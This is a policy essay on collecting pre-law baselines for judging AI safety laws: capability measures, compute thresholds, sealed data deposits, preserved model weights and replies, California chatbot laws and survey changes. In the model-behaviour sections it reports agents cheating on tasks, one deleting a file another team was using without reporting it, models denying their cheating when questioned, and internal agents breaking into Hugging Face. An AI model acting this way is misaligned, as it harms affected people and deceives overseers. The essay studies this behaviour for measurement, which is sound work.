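METR's measurements have always been weakest for the longest tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the task set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time. If a model can do half of all tasks of a certain length, about 94 percent of random sets of 14 will contain between 4 and 10 tasks that it can do. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but these are expensive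 to calibrate. If five people each spend 40 hours on each of 20 tasks, the work takes 4,000 hours and costs $600,000 at $150 an hour.

METR also changed the measure in January 2026, when it added tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the change, reports that METR's earlier estimate had the horizon doubling every seven months, or a little more than tripling each year, while the revised figures showed recent models improving about tenfold a year. Some of the difference was probably real acceleration and some came from the new tasks. METR still publishes the old version for models up to November 2025, so researchers can compare the two on the same models. In March it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which it could do because it had kept the result of every run. The series has gaps because METR doesn't have time to test every model. In May it listed Claude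 Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those it hadn't measured.

The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. Models do worse on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. A law's effect on harm could easily depend on when models become good at this kind of work, so the baseline should include some of it even though it is harder to score.

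### What to store with each score

A score recorded without its test method will be almost useless ten years later. The same model can get very different scores under different methods, and a small change in method can look like progress.

| What to store | Why a later researcher needs it |
|---|---|
| Every task, and the result on each one | To drop faulty tasks and link tests question by question |
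| The exact model version and its reasoning setting | One product name can cover several models, or one model at several levels of effort |
| The tools and software around the model | A model that can search files or run code may pass tasks it would otherwise fail |
| The number of attempts and how they count | A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time succeeds at least once in six independent tries 88 percent of the time |
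| The cost, including limits on time and text | A low score may only mean that the model ran out of budget |
| Human results, including failures | Average times from successful people alone can make a hard task look quick |
| The grading rules and full transcripts | Models sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the grader, and a reviewer may find this only later |

Developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates its score. Keeping questions private is the usual but imperfect solution. In a simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), private questions narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. A sensible compromise is to publish a sample of the questions and store the rest securely, along with each model's answers.

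Data on human performance are the most likely to become impossible to collect later. In early 2025 METR found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) repeated the experiment a year later and thought AI was probably helping more, but considered the new data only very weak evidence of how much. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who were running several AI agents at once. Good programmers who are willing to work without AI, or still practised at it, will presumably become even harder to find.

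Comparing an old model with a new one avoids that problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a piece of AI training code run faster, with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Researchers in 2030 could repeat this with a 2026 model and a 2030 model if someone has kept the 2026 model and the task.

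Each record also needs two dates, the model's public release and its first use inside the company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. If capabilities are dated only by public release, such an incident could appear to come before the ability that caused it. The gap between the two dates also affects estimates of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times once it included recent internal models.

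### Training computation

Training computation is worth recording separately because SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their computation had usually been too high. Anyone who relied on those estimates might have put several models on the wrong side of the threshold.

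Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, since one model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is enough to qualify. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that this count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded the threshold. If so, the company would have to publish a report on each of those models when it is new, but not on most of its other models.

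Researchers could compare models just above the threshold with models just below it, which would give them a larger sample than comparing the handful of companies near it. But the same companies build both groups of models. If SB 53 makes Anthropic improve its safety testing, its smaller models will probably benefit too, and the comparison will show little or no effect.

The ability of models at the 10²⁶-operation threshold also changes over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, although the plausible range runs from no change to fiftyfold. At their central estimate, a model that took 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take 10²⁶ in 2026 and fewer than 2 × 10²⁵ in 2027. A study that tracked models above 10²⁶ operations would therefore cover an increasingly capable group, and the group's harm rate could rise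 just because less capable models no longer reached the threshold. The baseline needs to record both computation and ability for models above and below the threshold.

Outsiders have to estimate computation from the number of chips, how long they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved (the utilisation):

$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{top speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

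Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, training takes 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations and the law covers the model, but at 35 percent it takes 0.91 × 10²⁶ and the law doesn't. Only the company knows which figure is right. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job with its chip-hours, chip type, model and data, and that auditors check the log. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it would also serve as a baseline. It should record when a company trains one model on another's output, because the model being trained then benefits from computation that may not appear in its own total.

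Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, is another useful series. OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026 and Anthropic did the same in December. Tracking loss doesn't require anyone to write new questions, but the figures can be compared over time only if the company keeps using the same text. Pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

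### Evidence that only the company holds

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause.

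The published evidence is suggestive but not very strong. It uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which gives an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, a return to its normal rate would also look like acceleration.

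METR relied more on evidence that the public can't see. It discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the company's forecasts. METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate and took no payment from Anthropic, so I would give its conclusion considerable weight. But a researcher in 2030 who wants to know whether a law slowed this acceleration will need the underlying numbers, measured the same way in 2026 and 2030.

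Summaries can lose important details even when nobody intends to mislead. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarizing a staff survey. Archives should therefore keep the original survey answers and both the public and private versions of each report.

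### Sealed, delayed or supervised

Anthropic said it redacted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial, but people who worry about AI safety have reason to take it seriously because a published shortcut could speed up every laboratory at once. Some records would also help thieves or hackers. These concerns don't justify destroying the records, and there are at least three ways to keep them without publishing them immediately.

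METR had supervised access, in which outsiders see the data on the company's terms and publish their conclusions. This gives the public an answer quickly, and the evaluators can ask staff what the numbers mean. But Anthropic could redact anything, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. That should help, but evaluators in 2026 can't ask questions that researchers will only think of in 2030, and the data may be gone by then.

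A sealed deposit deals with that problem. The company gives an encrypted copy of its records to an independent archive, and several people hold parts of the key so that nobody can open it alone. The company also publishes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing one digit in the file would change the hash, so researchers who open the file years later can check that nobody has altered it. A hash can't show that the original records were accurate or complete, and a dishonest company could deposit several versions and later reveal the most flattering one. An evaluator who has already seen the data should therefore check the deposit when the company makes it, and the archive should accept only one official version for each period.

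An archive that held every laboratory's secrets would attract spies. Its operators could reduce the risk by storing measurements, such as test scores, computation totals and survey answers, but not models or details of training methods.

Delayed release is simpler because everyone eventually gets the data, and most commercial secrets in AI lose their value quickly. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, rivals will on average take about five months to match a trick that halves it. After three years, the trick should be worth very little. Information about security weaknesses or weapons may stay dangerous for much longer and would need separate treatment. The public gets no benefit from the data until it is released, and delay works only if the company can't cancel the release.

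The best arrangement is probably a sealed deposit every quarter, with supervised access for approved researchers from the start and most of the data published after about three years. Companies might do this voluntarily, but a legal duty would be safer because companies with embarrassing data have less reason to volunteer.

The deposit should include the company's own forecasts, such as Anthropic's predictions for a future model, which METR saw. A dated forecast made before a law passes is an unusually direct estimate of what would have happened without the law. For example, a company might predict in December 2026 that its best model a year later will score 8 on some index, assuming no new rules. If a law passes in the spring and the model scores 7, the law may have slowed the company down, or the forecast may have been too optimistic. Earlier forecasts and their results would show how often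 the company missed by that much when no new law had passed.

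## Model behaviour: keeping old models and repeating the same tests

Two models with the same capability scores can behave very differently. If a user mentions suicide, one may give a helpline number while the other ignores the remark. Safety laws are largely meant to change this kind of behaviour, so a baseline needs samples of it from before each law.

Most people use hosted models, which run on the developer's computers. The developer can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time, and outsiders can then no longer test the earlier version.

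### One product name, two behaviours

In an early demonstration, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI was still offering to programmers. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in the March version to 51.1 percent in the June version, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

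GPT-4's safety behaviour changed too. It directly answered 21 percent of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 percent in June. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), it answered 78 percent in March and 31 percent in June. If a safety law had taken effect that May, a before-and-after study would probably have credited the law with these drops.

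A model can also answer the same question differently twice, so the researchers measured how much of the change was due to chance. They ran the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on a set of opinion questions. The two March runs differed on 2.8 percent of answers and the two June runs on 7.0 percent, but the March and June versions differed on 27 percent.

Critics objected that the paper partly measured changes in format. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran and passed their tests fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks and graded the answers again, the share rose from 52 to 70 percent. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to give only the code. The prime number results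 are similar. The June version usually skipped the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt asked for and called almost every number composite. It got about half of the numbers right because half of them were composite.

Later tests suggest that a new version doesn't always behave differently. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported how often models cheated on its cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs for each model. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates for three successive OpenAI models were 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 percent. These differences could easily be due to chance. But Mengesha and colleagues' estimates imply that OpenAI's models improved sharply within 2025 in conversations about self-harm. Researchers have to keep sampling because they can't assume either stability or change.

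### Storing the replies

Storing outputs is the cheaper way to preserve a record of a model's behaviour. Researchers give each important model the same prompts at regular intervals and keep every reply in full. They also record the date, the exact version, the settings and the system prompt (the instructions a company places before the user's message).

Chen and colleagues used a setting that makes replies vary less, which is sensible for arithmetic. To measure how often the public receives dangerous replies, researchers should use the settings the public gets and ask each question many times. If a model gives a dangerous reply to a prompt once in 100 tries, a researcher needs about 300 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing one, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

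Anyone with an account can build an archive of model replies, much as researchers could crawl websites before the GDPR without asking the owners. But if people start to worry in 2029 about chatbots that flatter users into bad investments, an archive of replies about weapons and prime numbers won't show whether the 2026 models did this.

### Storing the model

A saved snapshot of a model would let researchers put new questions to it later. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models and, more speculatively, the models' own welfare. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI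 labs.

Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights doesn't give outsiders access to them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. The company hopes to make past models public again "at some point". The promise is also voluntary, and nobody has to keep the weights if Anthropic closes.

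Serving a model to the public costs far more than storing it. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. By comparison, the weights of a model with two trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up 4 terabytes. Storing one copy at $20 per terabyte per month would cost less than $1,000 a year.

Researchers would need to run an old model only occasionally. A reader commenting on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* expected that this would take negligible computing, but that reinstalling the software might be harder. Developers should therefore store the software as well, and check every year that the old model still starts. If the restarted model's answers to old prompts match its stored replies, apart from chance variation, researchers can be fairly confident that they are studying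 the original model.

Reproducing a chatbot takes more than its weights, because its replies also depend on its system prompt, on filters that block some messages, and on any tools or memory it uses. If a developer keeps the weights but loses the filters, later tests will make the old product look more dangerous than it was. Later studies will also need a record of the attacks people used at the time. A jailbreak invented in 2030 might defeat every model from 2026, but that wouldn't show how vulnerable those models were to the attacks in use in 2026.

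The main security risk is theft, since whoever steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Developers can reduce the risk by encrypting old weights and storing them offline. For most models, the potential harm also shrinks with time, because newer, cheaper models match their abilities. A model that is unusually good at hacking or biology needs stronger protection for longer. All old weights should stay with the developer, which could run researchers' questions on its own machines and return the replies. Publishing a hash of the weights at release would let an auditor check later that they haven't changed.

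Developers could also test each model thoroughly just before withdrawing it. Anthropic already interviews models when it retires them, asking about their development and recording any preferences they express, and keeps the transcripts. It could run a few hundred standard safety tests at the same time for very little money.

### Keeping the grader

An archive of thousands of replies is too large for people to grade by hand, so researchers often use another AI model as the judge. If they replace the judge, the scores can move even though the behaviour hasn't. Let $r$ be the true share of bad replies, $s$ the share of bad replies the judge catches, and $f$ the share of acceptable replies it wrongly flags. The share it flags overall is

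$$\text{flagged} = s\,r + f\,(1-r).$$

Suppose the old judge catches 70 percent of bad replies and wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable ones. The new judge catches 95 percent and wrongly flags 2 percent. Between the two measurements, a law halves the true rate:

| | True rate | Flagged by old judge | Flagged by new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 4% | 3.76% | 5.72% |
| After the law | 2% | 2.38% | 3.86% |

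When the new judge grades both the stored replies from before the law and the replies from after it, the rate falls from 5.72 to 3.86 percent, or by about a third. A researcher who instead compares the old judge's score from before the law (3.76 percent) with the new judge's score from after it (3.86 percent) sees no fall and concludes that the law did nothing.

That still understates the improvement, because the new judge's false alarms appear in both figures. If people have graded a few hundred of the replies by hand, researchers can estimate $s$ and $f$ and rearrange the formula:

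$$r = \frac{\text{flagged} - f}{s - f}.$$

This gives 4 percent before and 2 percent after. People's standards can drift too, so the graders should see old and new replies mixed together, without dates.

The judge may be a hosted model that its developer changes or withdraws, so an archive should record the judge's version and instructions, and preferably use a judge whose weights anyone can download and keep. Chen and colleagues could answer the objection about formatting because they still had the replies. If they had kept only the scores, readers would have known that 10 percent of the June answers passed, but not why.

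### A baseline from December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a month later and the Illinois audits begin in January 2028, so these results can serve as a baseline for both.

One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The benchmark has 25 such scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, for a total of at least 125 runs per model.

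| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Suppose a researcher wants to know in 2028 whether the rate for Anthropic's models has fallen from 4.1 to 2 percent. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, the number of runs needed for each model is

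$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.041 \times 0.959 + 0.02 \times 0.98)}{(0.041-0.02)^2} \approx 1{,}050.$$

In 125 runs, a cheating rate of 4.1 percent is about five cases and a rate of 2 percent is two or three, so chance alone could explain the difference. Detecting a halving of GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent rate would take about 5,800 runs of each model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a few dozen runs would be enough to detect a large improvement. Gray Swan or the developers should do the extra runs while these models are still available.

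To draw conclusions about tasks in general, researchers need more scenarios as well as more runs. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 percent, however often Gray Swan repeats the test. It might have scored 0 or 8 percent on a different set of 25 scenarios.

Researchers also have to decide in advance which models to compare. If a study took Gemini 3.8 Flash as Google's baseline and a later model that behaved like Gemini 4 Neon as the follow-up, cheating would seem to have fallen by 87 percent, although both Gemini models existed before New York's law. A safer plan is to compare each company's most capable public models on fixed dates, and to compare its most widely used models separately. The tracker's publicity also complicates comparisons, because companies at the bottom of a public ranking have a reason to improve that has nothing to do with any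 law.

Results from other tests can't fill gaps in this series. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK institute's tasks all involve hacking, and that the institute counts as cheating any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent of those runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent comes from Gray Swan's scenarios, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI nearly eliminated cheating in five months. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's scenarios would show how much of the difference comes from the models rather than the tests.

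Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so later researchers will depend on one startup still existing and cooperating. Depositing sealed copies of the scenarios, grading rules and full transcripts would remove that dependence. The UK institute found that models often failed to admit they had cheated when questioned afterwards, so a model's own account can't replace the transcripts.

### California's chatbot laws

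California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which the law defines as systems with human-like replies that can meet a user's social needs. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*, the bill was introduced on 30 January 2025, the governor signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, with annual reporting starting on 1 July 2027.

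California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. Each year, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The first reports will cover 2026, when the law already applied, so the reports won't include referral counts for 2025.

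The counts will be hard to interpret even as a series that starts in 2026. The law restricts the reports to the number of referrals and a description of the operator's protocols, so they can't include how many people used the chatbot or how many were in distress. Operators must measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods", but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, so two operators may count different things. The counts will also include referrals where the chatbot gave a helpline number and then encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts anyway.

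The replies themselves would have been a much better baseline. Ideally, researchers working with clinicians would have begun sampling them before the bill appeared in January 2025. They could have played several kinds of user:

- someone who says outright that they want to die
- someone who only hints at it, after an hour of talking about other things
- someone who turns down the helpline number and wants to keep talking
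- someone who mentions being 14
- someone who is sad but in no danger, or a student writing an essay about suicide, to show whether the chatbot refers people who don't need it

Researchers would have kept the full text of each conversation and graded whether the chatbot made a referral, how soon it did so, and whether its other replies discouraged self-harm.

Researchers can still recover some of this. If an operator or its supplier has kept a 2025 model, researchers can run these conversations on it now. They also need the system prompt and filters from 2025, since companion apps often give the same underlying model many personalities. Operators that already made referrals in 2025 may have counts or logs, which the state could request before the operators delete them. None of this would separate the law's effect from the effects of other events in 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a California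 teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI that August, and OpenAI's rate of undesired replies fell between then and October, while the bill was close to passing.

A second law, SB 1119, offers a better opportunity to collect baseline data. It is also called "Adam's Law", after Raine, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027 (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). Unless a parent changes the settings, children will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, using excessive flattery or discouraging breaks. Researchers can test for all of these now, and have almost seven months before most of the duties begin.

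SB 1119 may create an accidental experiment. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, and doesn't delay the deletion beyond the date the law takes effect. California laws normally take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them, so neither SB 243's duties nor SB 1119's replacements seem to apply in the first half of 2027. Researchers could sample chatbots in December, in the spring and again after July. If the reminders disappear in January and return in July, the law is very probably the reason. If operators keep them throughout, which seems more likely, the legal duty was not the only reason they had them.

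According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), a coalition of industry groups objected in January 2026 to another bill to amend SB 243 because nobody had yet been able to observe how the law worked. Their objection is correct as a point about evaluation, but the state would have learned little by waiting because nobody was collecting the models' replies.

### Tests and real conversations

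Scripted tests tend to be shorter and more orderly than real conversations, which can last for hours and drift between topics. Models may also behave differently when a situation looks artificial, and developers may train them on situations that resemble well-known tests. Gray Swan's 4.1 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on 4.1 percent of the work people give it.

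Still, a model's behaviour in tests probably reveals something about its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) quotes a similar view about higher-stakes settings. This supports using tests to rank models or follow a trend, but not treating a test score as a rate of harm.

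To estimate how often a chatbot fails in real use, researchers need to know what people talk to it about. They can then weight each type of conversation by its share of real use, as Waymo weights its human benchmark by where its cars drive. Suppose a chatbot fails 2 percent of tests in which a user states a suicidal intention outright and 20 percent of tests in which the user only hints at it. If the test has equal numbers of each, the overall failure rate is 11 percent. But if nine out of ten real users who express suicidal intention only hint at it, the rate is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18.2$ percent. This mix could change by 2030 even if the chatbot doesn't, and researchers can detect that only by sampling real conversations.

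Random sampling is inefficient for rare subjects such as suicidal thoughts. A company can instead use a classifier to pick out likely cases and sample those more heavily, and also sample some of the remaining conversations to find out what the classifier misses. Adam's Law won't provide such a sample, because operators will have to keep certain conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it only if they have sent the required notice or know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed. They will have to keep those records for at least three years. The records will be valuable for investigating individual cases, but researchers won't be able to use them to calculate how often chatbots respond well.

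People in distress have good reason to object to strangers reading what they wrote, and some might stop seeking help if they thought it could happen. Asking for consent respects that objection, but the people who agree may differ from those who don't. Deleting every conversation quickly protects privacy best but leaves nothing to grade again. The June 2026 version of California's SB 1119, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), would have required children's conversations to be deleted within 48 hours by default and let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data. The enacted law contains neither provision.

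As a reasonable compromise, the company could draw a small random sample of conversations each month, grade it automatically on its own systems, and release only the counts. Clinicians could check the grades on conversations whose users have consented, and write fictional versions that keep the situation but change every personal detail. Adding these versions to the fixed test prompts would make the tests more realistic without exposing anyone. The company would delete most of the sampled text after a year or two. If it changes its automatic grader before then, it should grade the text it still holds with both the old and new graders, because nobody can link the old and new results once the text is deleted.

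## Employment: a missing month, a changed question and data held by private firms

Governments were counting jobs long before chatbots existed, so employment ought to have the best baseline of any outcome that AI laws might affect. The main American source is the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and that provides the official unemployment rate. But the survey missed a month in the last quarter of 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect. In the same quarter, the Census Bureau changed the question it uses to measure how many businesses use AI.

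### The month nobody surveyed

The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and nobody carried out the October interviews for the Current Population Survey. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, staff did not collect the missing answers later. Each interview concerns one week, and few people could say accurately months afterwards whether they had looked for work that week. Employers keep payroll records, so BLS could still collect their October figures. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of BLS, explained this difference in a post quoted in Wiseman's *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report due to 43-day shutdown*.

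In *A Missing Piece*, Rodgers calls the missing month the first gap in a public monthly series that goes back to January 1976. Nine earlier government shutdowns overlapped with the interviews but did not stop them.

One missing month barely affects a ten-year trend in unemployment. BLS averaged the other 11 months to get a figure for 2025, though it published no estimate for the fourth quarter. The loss is greater for research that follows individuals. Households answer for four months, drop out for eight and return for another four. Eight groups of households will now have at most seven interviews instead of eight. Someone who lost a job in early October and found another by early November would appear as employed in both September and November. Answers to the extra questions on education normally asked in October are also missing. They would have been useful for studying AI, because young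 people who can't find a first job sometimes stay in education.

The November data were weaker than usual because only 64.0 percent of households responded, the lowest rate on record. The average over the previous year was 68.4 percent.

### A wider question about AI

Since September 2023 the Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which it runs every two weeks. The bureau originally asked whether firms had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed that phrase to "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used AI only to write adverts could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

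The share of firms that said yes rose from about 10 percent to 17 or 18 percent, which the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes to the new wording. The paper adds that the old wording had already misled researchers. Surveys of workers suggested that 35 to 40 percent used AI at work, but the Census figure for firms was 5 to 7 percent, and several early papers concluded that businesses were slow to adopt AI.

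A later researcher can't repair the series by multiplying all the old figures by 1.8. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that the jump varied from 47 percent in professional services to 159 percent in manufacturing. His figures imply that measured use in manufacturing went from about 4.7 to 12.2 percent, but multiplying 4.7 by 1.8 gives only 8.5 percent. For professional services, the same correction gives about 41 percent, while measured use under the new question was 33 percent.

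The bureau could have avoided this by asking a random half of the firms the old question and the other half the new one. Both halves would have answered in the same two weeks and would have been alike except for chance, so any larger difference between their answers would have come from the wording. About 20,000 firms respond in each round. With 10,000 in each half, the margin of error on the difference would have been roughly

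$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.01,$$

or 1 percentage point, on a gap of about 8. A single industry needs more rounds. If 1,000 manufacturers answered each time, the margin for manufacturing would be about 3.4 points after one round and 1.4 after six.

The bureau could instead have asked every firm both questions to see which firms answer no to the first and yes to the second. But answering the first question might affect how a firm answers the second. Either method would still be worth using in 2027, though the gap between the two questions may differ from 2025 if firms have since moved from using AI in marketing to using it in production.

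### Health insurance in 2014

The Census Bureau had changed a survey's questions before, in the case that Kay and Migueis give as a warning. Researchers had long complained that its annual survey overcounted people without health insurance. The figure was meant to include only people who were uninsured for all of the previous calendar year, but it was about as high as other surveys' counts of people uninsured on a given day. People were apparently forgetting insurance they had held many months earlier. After more than a decade of research, the bureau introduced better questions in early 2014, just as the main parts of the Affordable Care Act took effect.

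The Census Bureau had tested the new questions in March 2013. *Changing the CPS Health Insurance Questions* (Brault, Medalia and colleagues, 2013) reports that 10.6 percent of people were uninsured under the new questions and 12.5 percent under the old ones. But the test did not cleanly randomise households between the two versions. For the new questions, interviewers called back households that had already finished the survey, and only 43.1 percent took part, compared with 90.7 percent in the regular survey. *Understanding the New Current Population Survey Health Insurance Questions* (Pascale, Boudreaux and King, 2014) analysed the same test slightly differently and found a gap of 1.4 points, with a margin of error that put it anywhere from about zero to nearly 3. The Affordable Care Act's first-year effect was about that size, so the test was too imprecise to correct for the change in questions.

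In 2014 the bureau gave the new insurance questions to the whole sample of about 98,000 addresses. It also changed its income questions that year, but randomly split the sample between the old and new versions. The Census Bureau's *Description of the 2014 Current Population Survey Annual Social and Economic Supplement* says that about 68,000 addresses got the old income questions and 30,000 got the new ones. A similar split for health insurance would have linked the old and new insurance series.

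Researchers could no longer use this survey to compare years before and after the change. The uninsured rate was 15.4 percent for 2012 under the old questions and 13.3 percent for 2013 under the new ones. Someone who ignored the change would see a fall of 2.1 points before most of the law took effect. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Census Data Show Uninsured Rate Edged Down Slightly in 2013* avoided this error by taking its historical comparisons from another Census survey, the American Community Survey, whose questions had not changed.

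Researchers could still measure changes in insurance coverage. The new questions covered 2013 as well as 2014, which gave one year of baseline, and the Commonwealth Fund's *US Census Data Shows Uninsured Americans Drop* reports that the uninsured rate fell from 13.3 to 10.4 percent between those years. The American Community Survey, which had not changed, showed almost the same fall, from 14.8 to 12.0 percent, according to *Who Gained Insurance Coverage in 2014*. Researchers also used that survey to compare states that expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, with states that didn't, and places where many people had been uninsured with places where few had, according to *The three‐year impact of the Affordable Care Act on disparities*.

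The Real-Time Population Survey is a partial substitute of this kind. It has measured individuals' use of generative AI since August 2024. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers said they used it at work. Workplace use in the survey grew fastest in the quarter to November, so a little of the jump in the Census figures may have been real. But the survey covers workers rather than firms, and only generative AI.

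### What employers report

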